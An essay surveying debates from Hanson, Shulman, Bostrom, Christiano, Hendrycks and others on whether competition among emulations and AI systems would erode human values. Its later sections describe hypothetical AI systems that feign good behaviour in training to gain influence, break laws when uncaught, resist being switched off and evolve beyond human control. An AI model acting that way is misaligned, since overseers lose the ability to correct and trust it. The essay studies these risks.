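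He thought ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains Shulman described. Before copying itself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its upkeep. He noted that farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough, even though they did not belong to a superorganism.

Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that one clan would grow until it filled the world. It is weaker against the inspection treaties, which require only that each side trust its own inspectors. The treaties' success depends more on computer security, since a government that could tamper with the visiting inspectors' minds could cheat undetected.

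### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded his 1994 idea into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He still assumed that emulations would come before human-level AI, expected them within about a century, and used economics and other social sciences to work out what would follow. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Hanson expected his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and for at least 10% in any case.

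As in the 1994 essay, employers would copy a few outstanding workers many times, and wages would fall to near the cost of the hardware. The population could reach trillions within a few years. Hanson expected firms to copy whole teams that already worked well together. He also expected most workers to have a subjective age of 50 or more, when he thought they would be at their best.

Emulations can run faster on more hardware, and most would run much faster than a human brain. At a thousand times human speed, a one-hour flight would feel like about forty days. Emulations would therefore crowd into a few dense, hot cities. They would live and work mainly in virtual reality, where comfortable surroundings cost very little.

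Hanson's digital workers would still get tired. He used research in which people's mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest, so they need to spend roughly a tenth of the working day on breaks. He expected employers to design many tasks to last about an hour, give them to temporary copies, and then delete the copies. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a digital surgeon after one good night's sleep, runs a copy until it is tired, then deletes it and starts another from the same saved state.

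Employers could treat holidays in the same way. One original emulation relaxes every day. Each morning the firm makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Each copy remembers a life of constant holidays, although 99.9% of the emulations are at work at any moment.

Hanson nevertheless expected emulations to remain human in most respects. They would have friends, lovers, rivals and clans of fellow copies, which might handle their finances and represent them in law and politics. He conceded that many of the most productive might accept changes to their minds that reduced sexual desire. Emulations would be poor in that they had to work most of the time, but they need not suffer hunger, disease or dirt. Because nearly everyone would be poor, few would be ashamed of it.

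Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that this economy would double about once a month, compared with once every 15 years at present. He reasoned that the supply of workers limits growth today, and that factories can already produce machines equivalent to their own in one to three months. The economist Bryan Caplan, his colleague at George Mason University, called the forecast the book's craziest claim in his review for Econlib. Caplan expected zoning laws, shortages of raw materials and many other bottlenecks to slow growth long before it reached that pace. If he was right, competition would also have fewer generations per calendar year in which to change emulations before people could respond.

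Biological humans would again live on their investments. Hanson thought they could reasonably hope to become the new economy's retirees, protected by the same laws and financial system that emulations relied on. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described a bleaker version in which many people scrape by on small savings. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the book, described this as unlikely unless people lost their property or had very large families.

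Caplan pointed out in Econlib that one human year would contain thousands of years of emulation history. If each generation of emulations had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a human year would be about 40%, which corresponds to roughly a hundred generations (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). This holds only if the risk never falls, but laws that had survived for a thousand subjective years might be hard to overturn. Caplan quoted Hanson's reply at Econlib (2016): he had offered a hope and no guarantee, and could say little about what came after the first year or two.

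### How much of a person a worker needs to be

Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but thought the process would go further than producing hard-working people. In the Slate Star Codex post *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014), he had already argued that harsh competition among minds that can edit themselves and each other must remove everything that does not directly increase output, including love, family, art and hobbies. The title refers to "a Disneyland with no children", Bostrom's phrase for a brilliant civilisation without conscious inhabitants.

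His review of *The Age of Em* describes how this might happen. A company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to feed their families, and its chief executive wants a yacht. A parent drives one of the cars to a child's football practice. The company then replaces the workers with robots, and the inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Later, its shareholders are automated banks and its customers are automated mining firms. Each change raises profits, and in the end the economy produces goods only for itself.

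Alexander thought emulations were an early stage of this process. Drugs can already sharpen concentration and suppress sexual desire, and software edits could do both without harming a body. Employers might also control the part of a worker's mind that produces pleasure, so that she wanted to think only about her task. He doubted that calling such a worker conscious would mean much.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this view underestimated how useful human habits are. He argued that breaks make even motivated people more productive, that letting their minds wander helps people notice problems and opportunities they would miss while focused, and that love and sex help them form working relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expected employers to try to adapt them before discarding them. He added that people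 already admire many workaholics, including Alexander, who wrote long essays while working full-time as a psychiatrist. Hanson argued that if these workaholics' lives have value, the lives of emulations who resemble them could too.

Hanson's examples refute the idea that only directly productive traits can survive. But they come from human brains, which nobody can copy or edit, and his own book shows how copying changes which traits are worth keeping. People need breaks because they get tired, but an employer who can start a rested copy every hour doesn't need to give breaks. Affection helps colleagues trust each other, but Shulman's clans could establish trust by testing and inspection. Mind-wandering looks more likely to survive, because many jobs involve searching for unexpected problems, though a firm might assign it to a few copies and keep the rest on task.

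Removing a trait could also be very profitable. A reader of Overcoming Bias imagined researchers who edit an emulation to do the same work with 10% less computing power and charge its copies 5% of their wages. Even with this fee, the edited copies would be cheaper to run, so they could take over an industry and the researchers would collect a share of all its wages. Most such edits might do damage because human minds are complicated, but researchers could test them on copies and would need only a few successes.

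Hanson limited his claim to the early years and said he could offer no long-term assurances. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long those years last. His case is persuasive while people understand emulated brains only well enough to adjust them, and it weakens as they learn to redesign them. It also depends on starting with a human brain. AI developers have not done this, so their systems don't come with a human need for rest or love that someone would have to remove. Alexander had doubted that developers would copy the brain, because engineers built cars and planes without copying muscles or birds.

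### Docility and fear

Caplan (2016) thought most emulations would be slaves with little personality. Most people would not regard them as human, so the law would not protect them. Their first owners would choose to copy the brains of docile people. They could then run a few dozen copies under threat of death to find out how much work each could do, and punish any later copy that fell short.

Hanson objected that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thought the best guide to emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, and in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* he wrote that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Caplan answered at Econlib that the research on this covers workers who can quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. He argued that slave-owners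 had used rewards as well as punishments because they didn't know what each slave could do, and a quota set too high would make them punish nearly everyone. Owners of identical emulations would know what each copy could do.

The Soviet example shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that they did it better than free scientists would have, and patriotism or ambition may have driven them too. Caplan's point about information is stronger, at least for repetitive jobs, but weaker for managers and inventors, whose tasks keep changing. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, added that a human owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for about three years of their own time. Hanson also objected, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent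 treatment or die against their will.

In a summary for Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that docile emulations would be good for biological humans. He expected people to stay in charge of robot-like emulations, but thought human-like ones would soon form a separate society, vastly outnumber their owners and probably do terrible things to them. This is an uncomfortable choice for anyone who wants both human control and human values, because the traits that would make emulations worth caring about might also make them dangerous. Caplan avoided the choice by denying that simulations would be conscious, in which case enslaving them would harm no one.

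### Whether selection could remove consciousness

If Caplan is right about simulations, emulations are not conscious, and a world that contained only emulations would lack consciousness even before competition had any effect. Bostrom's worry applies if digital minds can be conscious but could do the same work without consciousness, because an unconscious version that cost less would then have an advantage. If the processes that make a mind capable also make it conscious, selection for capable minds would preserve consciousness, although it would not make the experiences pleasant.

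Nobody in the debate had evidence to settle which of these is true. When Tom West, an Econlib reader, suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and deleting its self-awareness, Hanson replied that no one knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do that. West answered that engineers able to emulate a brain would surely understand it far better than anyone does now, and would have unlimited copies to experiment on. Hanson's reply is a good reason to expect the first emulations to be as conscious as the people they came from, if simulations can be conscious at all, but a weaker reason to expect the same of their distant descendants.

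Bostrom's outsourcers also don't need to find such a part, because they hand over one ability at a time to whichever service is cheapest, and consciousness might depend on those abilities working together in one mind. Even if consciousness were not a disadvantage, it could disappear if engineers repeatedly redesigned minds and tested only their work, much as neutral stretches of text drifted in Hintze's experiments. A firm that judged its workers by their output would have no reason to notice the loss of consciousness.

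## The case that faithful copying and patience would protect values, 2003 to 2013

Selection can remove a trait such as a love of music only if some agents lack it. If digital minds copied themselves perfectly and nobody altered them, a population that started with humane values would keep them however fiercely its members competed. A second reply to the pessimists is that even if some agents lack such values, the others can keep pace by expanding first and only then using their resources for what they care about.

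### How computers suppress copying errors

A computer can copy more accurately than a cell because it can compare several copies and set each bit to whatever most of them have. Suppose a digital mind keeps three copies of the file that records its values, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting a particular bit wrong before the next check. The check gives the wrong result only if at least two copies have that bit wrong, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance drops to about one in a hundred million.

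Error-correcting codes give similar protection without whole extra copies. They add a few bits that record whether overlapping groups of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. If one bit flips, the groups that contain it no longer match their records, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit to flip back. According to *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), using a small constant multiple of the original storage can make errors in a long file as rare as desired, provided the errors occur independently. An earthquake can destroy every copy in a building at once, so the owner would also need copies elsewhere.

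In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, one of its authors worked out how to preserve a petabyte (about 8 million billion bits) for a billion years. The calculation assumes an error rate reported for ordinary computer memory and a daily majority vote among copies of the data.

| Copies | The petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | About two million bits are wrong |
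| 5 | 99.99% chance that every bit is right |

Keeping such a set in each of five places would make 25 copies. A reader asked whether a civilisation that used 96% of its storage for backups could still compete. The author replied that this would be a big handicap if it applied to all data, but a small one if it applied only to a few crucial files, such as the minds of some decision-makers.

Astronomers have argued over the same problem in self-replicating space probes. Sagan and Newman warned in 1983 that a mutant probe might multiply like a cancer until it had consumed the galaxy. Wiley (2011) replied in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that exploring every star would take only about 100 billion replications. A human body undergoes about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The comparison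 assumes that probes would guard against copying errors at least as well as cells do, and one runaway probe could do far more harm than one tumour. But engineers could also build in a check, suggested by the physicist Frank Tipler, that stops any altered probe from working.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, was less confident about the hardware, arguing that because no component is perfectly accurate, errors would build up over generations until the probes broke down. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that error correction and a cap on the number of generations would prevent this. For values, the breakdown Kowald describes is the milder danger, because a lineage that stops working can't outcompete humans.

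### What evolution needs besides copying

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that some replicators would hardly evolve at all. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought selection was bound to continue as long as resources were limited and competitors could pass on their traits. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out how strong the selection is, which biologists can calculate with Price's equation:

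change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. In the music lovers example, the covariance is −0.0025, which is the fall in their share from 50% to 49.75% in the first generation. If every agent loved music, the trait would not vary, so the covariance would be zero and competition would not change the share.

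Corporations compete and sometimes die, but a spin-off company inherits little from its parent, because the parent can't copy its chief executive. A company that no longer resembles its great-great-grandparent keeps almost nothing of what selection produced more than four generations earlier. A gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and DNA is copied accurately enough for the gene to last that long. Yudkowsky concluded that companies' complicated features come mainly from the people who design them, and that the threat of bankruptcy adds little.

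Molecule-sized machines that built copies of themselves would pass on their instructions very accurately, so they might not vary enough to evolve. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the instructions so that one wrong bit would scramble the whole set. A fault in assembly could still spread from machine to machine, as misfolded proteins called prions do in some brain diseases. Yudkowsky imagined a helpful fault that cut the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The improved machines would need about 100 million doublings to double their numbers relative to the others. After only 266 doublings, a single machine would have more descendants than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the machines would run out of material long before the fault made any difference.

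Yudkowsky was asking what evolution needs to build something complicated, but losing a value takes much less. A commenter on the essay gave the example of a replicator that could overrun everything after a single mutation broke its off switch. The commenter also pointed out that the fast colonists in Hanson's race for the stars could be there from the start and simply become more common. Accurate copying doesn't help against rivals like these, because it preserves their advantage as reliably as everyone else's values. Even if a lineage with such an advantage started as one agent in a million, it would eventually catch up with the others without a single copying error.

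### Variation by design

Agents that could copy themselves perfectly would still have reasons to change. In 2003 Robert Bradbury suggested on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists, that advanced civilisations might direct their own evolution and prefer not to spread. Hanson (2003), in *Re: Evolution*, answered that living things already influence their own evolution. Animals choose their mates, and some organisms mutate faster under stress, but selection still shapes them because it also acts on the inherited traits that govern mate choice and mutation rates. A digital mind's policy for redesigning itself would be another such trait. Hanson thought only control over the whole universe could end selection in the long run, since a power that ruled only the Earth might eventually have to compete with others elsewhere.

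A mind that checks every successor against its original goals could resist change far better than any animal, so mate choice is a poor model for it. But it would compete with minds that skipped the checks and immediately adopted every profitable redesign, so exact copying would not end variation.

Error correction also does not prevent changes that come from learning, as Bostrom had pointed out. Finnveden and colleagues add that learning might shift an AI system's goals if those goals are spread through all of its thinking, as human values seem to be. An institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, but rivals that kept everything they had learned might then outperform it.

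Small risks also add up over many changes. Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an AI that can't prove its changes correct has a fresh chance of going wrong each time it modifies itself. If that chance were one in a million, the AI would have about a 37% chance of keeping its goals through a million changes and almost none of keeping them through ten million. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove changes correct in systems that learn the way current AI does. Software is also easier to edit than a brain, so an AI's goals might drift faster than human values have unless someone works hard to prevent it.

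Tomasik also quotes a later remark by Hanson about AI systems that keep their values in small, well-protected files. Hanson expected values to drift less within each such system, but still to change across the population as the more competitive systems gained influence.

### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 Shulman considered the harder case, in which rivals with different values already exist. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. In Hanson's race, colonists who spent their wealth on happiness would fall behind. The Eudaimonians avoid this by racing almost as hard as the Locusts and waiting to spend until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can.

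On the way, the Eudaimonians need only carry their instructions. Any self-replicating probe must hold an AI, star maps and a vast store of technical knowledge, and Shulman guessed that adding orders to create happy lives at the end would take perhaps a billionth more storage. Most of a probe is engines, fuel and machinery, so the extra data might slow it by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance events such as collisions would matter far more.

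Because the universe is expanding, no probe can ever reach galaxies beyond several billion light-years, so selection has only a limited number of rounds in which to favour the Locusts. In an endless universe, even a disadvantage of a trillionth would be too much, because the faster side would eventually surround the slower one and take nearly everything beyond. There is also less reason to race as space fills up. The Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last star systems they settled, since there would be nothing further to reach. Shulman noted that even an equal split with the Locusts could be half as good as having the whole universe, if neither side wasted anything.

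Patience depends on faithful copying here. An instruction that has no effect until the journey ends neither helps nor hinders along the way, and Hintze's experiments showed how such text decays. Shulman relied on error correction to prevent this decay. Error correction seems reasonable for an order stored in a file, but less so for a goal spread through a mind that keeps learning.

Hanson agreed that the strategy could work for a civilisation that controlled a large part of the early frontier, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

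### How much a fast coloniser would burn

The strategy pays off only if the race leaves something to spend. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how much matter and energy very fast colonisation would use. Suppose a civilisation makes a fraction f of its launch supplies into probes and turns the rest into energy to accelerate them. With perfect conversion, the probes' speed is

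v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. If the civilisation uses half its supplies as fuel, the probes travel at 87% of the speed of light. Using nine-tenths gets them to 99.5%, and using 99% gets them to 99.995%. A Locust that has already burned most of its supplies therefore gains very little speed by burning more.

Practical limits may come sooner. Probes need fuel to brake, and at high speed a collision with a grain of dust releases energy explosively, while even thin gas irradiates the probe. Sandberg estimated that one solar system has enough matter and energy to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light. To give each probe 100 million times as much energy, a civilisation would need to collect it from a region only a few hundred times as wide, because volume grows with the cube of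 width. Sandberg concluded that even very fast expansion would use a tiny part of the resources it reached.

Long flights also mean fewer generations, which gives selection fewer chances to act. Sandberg's probes can fly straight to distant galaxies, whereas Hanson's colonists hop between nearby stars.

A group that delays its launch can arrive first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches at once and takes 240 years to reach a target 200 light-years away. A weaker group first collects resources from nearby stars, then launches faster probes and gets there after 214 years. The stronger group could have done the same. If both sides know each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, so a Locust's single-mindedness may matter less than each side's starting resources.

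Sandberg did find situations in which colonists might burn a lot of resources. A dangerous route could require huge numbers of spare probes. Rivals already at the speed limit could keep launching more probes in the hope that one would get through first. Groups billions of light-years apart can't enforce rules on each other, so they would have to agree on any rules before leaving.

### Whether selection favours patience

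In 2013 the AI researcher Paul Christiano extended the argument to competition in general. He argued that evolution doesn't favour selfishness as such, because someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to survive and gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) discusses his argument at length.

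Christiano thought selfishness had done well in the past for two reasons. Animals mostly act on short-term urges and don't plan backwards from a distant goal, so those with an urge to expand did best. People can plan, but they can't copy their values exactly. Children differ from their parents, and a charitable foundation must keep hiring outsiders to last, and they bring their own values. Machines that can plan ahead and copy their goals faithfully would have neither problem.

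Christiano expected selection to favour patience instead. Suppose two investors start with the same amount and earn 5% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends a fifth of the return. After about 480 years, the patient investor is a hundred times richer. Christiano thought that people's long-term wishes were kinder than their short-term ones, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

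The arithmetic is the same as in the music lovers example, and the patient altruist wins by living like the rival who gave up music. This protects altruism as a plan for the distant future, but not everyday kindness.

Tomasik accepted that selection need not eliminate altruism, because some altruists will plan as shrewdly as anyone, but he doubted that they would win. Companies, armies and rich people also plan ahead, and he couldn't see what extra strategies an altruist would gain by caring about events a million years away. Selfish people who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient. He also thought that much of today's altruism comes from emotions that selection could remove, and that values change unpredictably even without selection. Because plausible theories often make opposite predictions, he trusted the present more as a guide and expected something like today's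 mix of mostly self-serving elites and a few altruists.

His objection is strong against the prediction that altruists will gain an advantage, but weaker against the claim that they can keep their share. If selfish and altruistic planners are equally patient, patience favors neither side.

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) argues that values that encourage expansion will tend to control more of the future. It argues that this selection will probably be stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, unless the civilisation fixes its values early. It also acknowledges Shulman's point that agents with other aims could colonise first and pursue those aims later, so the strength of the effect depends on which values are competing. People who want as many happy lives as possible might expand almost as eagerly as Locusts, while people who object to polluting space would have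 to compromise on that objection or accept less territory.

### Endless contests and goals that cannot wait

Shulman's race ends at the last galaxy, but competition in a market can go on indefinitely. If a digital worker earns just enough to pay for its hardware and its competitors never relax, it can't save its music for later, because later will be just as hard. On Earth, the Eudaimonians' strategy would work only if something ended the competition, or if they became rich enough to stop worrying about it.

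War could also keep the race in space from ending. Sandberg assumes that nobody can profitably seize another group's resources, because the owners could destroy those resources first. That threat would not deter an invader who only wanted the owners gone. If attack were easier than defence, the Eudaimonians would have to keep arming even after they had settled their last star, and could use only their remaining resources for anything else.

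Rivals might agree to stop, but they would have to trust each other. In *Re: predictions if wave passed here*, Hanson (2000) compared colonists to companies that all want high prices but are each tempted to secretly undercut the others. Intelligence and compassion don't solve this problem, because the difficulty is making a promise others can rely on.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) contrasts true Locusts with an AI that wants to make paperclips. The AI could make a deal with the Eudaimonians because it would rather not waste a galaxy on a slightly faster launch. The Locusts value burning resources for its own sake, so there is nothing to agree on with them. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require preventing such agents from arising or growing powerful, and he finds the amount of control this would take frightening.

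He also lists values that can put even patient agents at a disadvantage. Some people refuse to lie or steal, whatever they might gain by it. Others have to protect fragile biological humans while they compete. An agent that doesn't mind its values changing can also save the resources that others use to preserve theirs.

Avoiding suffering can't be postponed either. If the fastest way to expand involved creating minds that suffered, the Eudaimonians would have to accept the suffering or fall behind. Shulman thought the probes would add little to the total, because most of their mass would be engines, fuel and shielding, and very little would be computing hardware. That is less reassuring about an economy on Earth, where digital workers would mostly be computing.

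Waiting could also change the people who wait. Carlsmith suggests that agents who come to value power for its own sake may have an advantage over those who value it only as a means. A Eudaimonian who spent a billion years gathering resources would be under that pressure the whole time. Error correction could keep the original instructions intact, but the Eudaimonians would still have to want to carry them out when the time came. A plan to create happy lives at the end of the race would also come too late for people alive during it.

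## The dispute over natural selection among AI systems, 2019 to 2026

The emulations in Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios begin as copies of people, whereas a language model begins as a network of random numbers. Developers have a computer adjust these numbers in small steps to improve the model's performance, first at predicting human writing and then at other tasks. Writers on trained AI have therefore worried more about the unwanted drives that training and competition might add than about the human traits that competition would remove.

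### Influence-seeking as a by-product of training

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described training as searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping the ones that score well. If the search finds a system that wants influence and understands that its developers will deploy it only if it does its tasks well, the system will do them well. Its developers then can't use its score to tell it apart from a system that just wants to do what it was built for.

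Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system some reason to seek influence, while few match what the developers intended, so influence-seekers could be more common than systems with the intended goals. But training changes a system gradually, and the system might settle on roughly the right goal while it is still too simple to gain anything by scheming. On balance, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

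Once deployed, such systems would at first gain influence by being useful. If people gave more power to the systems that seemed nicest, seeming nice would become the best way to get power. Automated inspectors might help, but they would be trained in a similar way and could seek influence too. Eventually people might depend on so many automated systems that they could not recover if a large number failed at once. A war or a cyberattack could then give the influence-seekers their first good reason to stop cooperating. People could also lose control quietly, for example when a general gives an order and an automated army ignores it.

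A commenter on the post spelled out the Darwinian part of the argument, which is that systems that try to increase their power and numbers tend to succeed, so they will spread unless people weed them out. This reasoning is sound, but it leaves open whether training produces such systems.

### Hendrycks's two premises

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, tried to make the case from two premises, without relying on any particular failure of training.

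1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI, because competition between companies and between armies weakens human safety measures.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it produces altruism will not hold between AIs and people.

He concluded that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build selfish ones that outcompete them.

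In support of the first premise, Hendrycks argued that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. AI systems differ, new ones resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some spread more than others. He thought the strength of selection would depend on how fast AIs change, how varied they are and how fiercely their owners compete. A company that checks its AI's work may find no mistakes for a year, decide that checking is a waste of money and stop. Its rivals then have to do the same. In a hypothetical war he described, commanders expect a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons and certain defeat without them, so they deploy the weapons.

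For the second premise, he compared an AI that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also commit a crime when that is to its advantage. A company will also hesitate to switch off an AI that its daily operations depend on, so over time the AIs still running will tend to be those that are hard to switch off, even if nobody wanted that.

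Hendrycks argued that the usual explanations for why animals help each other may not give AIs reason to help people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a far more capable AI. Natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds what the helper loses. But AIs will resemble each other much more than they resemble us, and we are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Cooperative groups can outcompete uncooperative ones, but a group of AIs would gain nothing by including slower humans. Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs act on them. An AI sincerely trying to maximise pleasure in the world might replace people with digital minds that need less space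 and energy.

The argument's weak point is the word "selfish", which Hendrycks applied to any behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. An AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed is selfish in this sense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, gives another example, an AI that helps engineers build more intelligent AIs that people understand less well. This broad definition makes the second premise easy to accept, but the premise doesn't show that AIs will deceive people or seize power. That conclusion rests on examples like the law-breaking AI, whose success depends on what customers, courts and regulators will tolerate.

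Hendrycks also described a possible end point, "fitness convergence". If AIs could edit their own goals, those that came to value their own spread above everything else would displace the rest. Shulman's patient Eudaimonians are a partial answer to this, since an agent with other goals can act like a fitness-maximiser until the competition ends.

### Remedies and a demand for a model

Hendrycks thought none of his proposed remedies was enough on its own and recommended using many at once. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but a system may learn only to pass the test, like the Volkswagen cars that were programmed to reduce emissions during inspections. Developers can add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks harmful actions, and use tools to examine a network's inner workings. They can have an AI consult a simulated parliament in which each moral theory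 has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, so that no single theory is carried to an extreme.

He also suggested an "AI Leviathan", an alliance of AIs that would band together against any AI that tried to seize power. It would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if it turned against people. He argued that governments should withhold legal rights from AIs for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to remove dangerous AIs, and that developers should avoid building AIs that can suffer. His most important proposal was for companies and countries to cooperate to end the competitive pressure, because a developer who adopts the other proposals alone may fall behind one who doesn't.

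The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why Hendrycks found his own argument so persuasive. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, posted on Marginal Revolution in April 2023, he noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80% without offering a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many. One of the two assumptions Cowen wanted in such a model was that people will, at least for a while, copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant.

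The other was that people can offer AIs contracts that pay by results, as employers do when they can't watch a worker's effort. In standard theory, a worker who doesn't mind risk can then perform as well as the employer could hope, though one who dislikes risk will slack to some extent. If AIs did no useful work at all, people would stop investing in them.

Cowen was right that the conclusion depends on how strong several opposing pressures are, which a verbal argument can't settle. Lo and Zhao, among others, have since built models. Cowen's second assumption is more fragile, because a contract works only if people can measure the results and control something the AI wants. Hendrycks expected people to lose both abilities as AIs became more capable.

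### AI as a domesticated animal

Cowen's first assumption has a biological counterpart in domestication. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but pointed out that dogs and dairy cows do too, since the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. They argued that Hendrycks defined natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then drew conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

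Boudry and Friederich borrowed a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately parents pass on their traits, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes have small effects. They added other dimensions on which AI development looks unusual.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development so far |
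|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Undirected mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate redesign by engineers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Selection | No one chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

The last row matters most to their argument. The third row is less reassuring, because bacteria also exchange genes, and a profitable but harmful trick may spread faster when competitors can copy it.

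Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeders have often wanted meek and obedient animals, and people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so competition among dogs produced docility. AI companies likewise decide which systems to develop and release, and OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself in the wild. Boudry and Friederich did not equate domestication with safety. Breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI while keeping full control of its reproduction.

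Boudry and Friederich qualified their reassurance. If AIs reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they wrote, the AIs would probably become dominant and resist attempts to switch them off. They called this "going feral". They doubted that very intelligent AIs would leave their own development to such a process when they could plan it. But Hanson's 2003 reply to Bradbury applies here. If several AIs plan their own redesign and compete, selection acts on their plans.

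### Breeders, ecosystems and evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry made the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, uses "evolvable AI" for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This closely matches the difference between domestication and going feral.

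Researchers already breed AI systems by variation and selection. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that one project, AutoML-Zero, evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations until they rediscovered central ideas of machine learning. Another project, the Darwin Gödel Machine, picks a programming agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests whether the new agent is better at fixing software bugs and solving coding problems. Since the agents modify themselves by programming, they also get better at the skill they need for self-modification.

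Müller and his co-authors thought such techniques were moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagreed in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because people had chosen the coding tests that determined which agents reproduced. Quillette published an edited version of his essay in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. Boudry is right that people do the selecting in this system, but the same software could use a different criterion, such as how much money an agent earns to pay for its own computing. Nobody would then have to approve each generation.

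The PNAS paper also argued that AI could become dangerous before it matched human intelligence. A system's intelligence may matter less than whether it is complex enough to keep evolving towards greater complexity. Bacteria can't think, but they evolve resistance to drugs that very clever people design, and people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. A self-copying program would need to be good at spreading and at surviving attempts to remove it, but could be poor at nearly everything else.

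### Whether greater intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Cattle stayed under control partly because breeders changed their milk and muscle rather than their ability to outwit farmers. A diagram in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* contrasts this with AI, where developers select for abilities that might let a system escape control. NeuroLogica Blog (2026) adds that humans have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

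Boudry answered that ability and ambition are separate. Chess programs surpassed every grandmaster long ago, and they are still just as easy to switch off. He expected AI systems to desire dominance only if someone programmed that desire in or thousands of generations of blind selection produced it.

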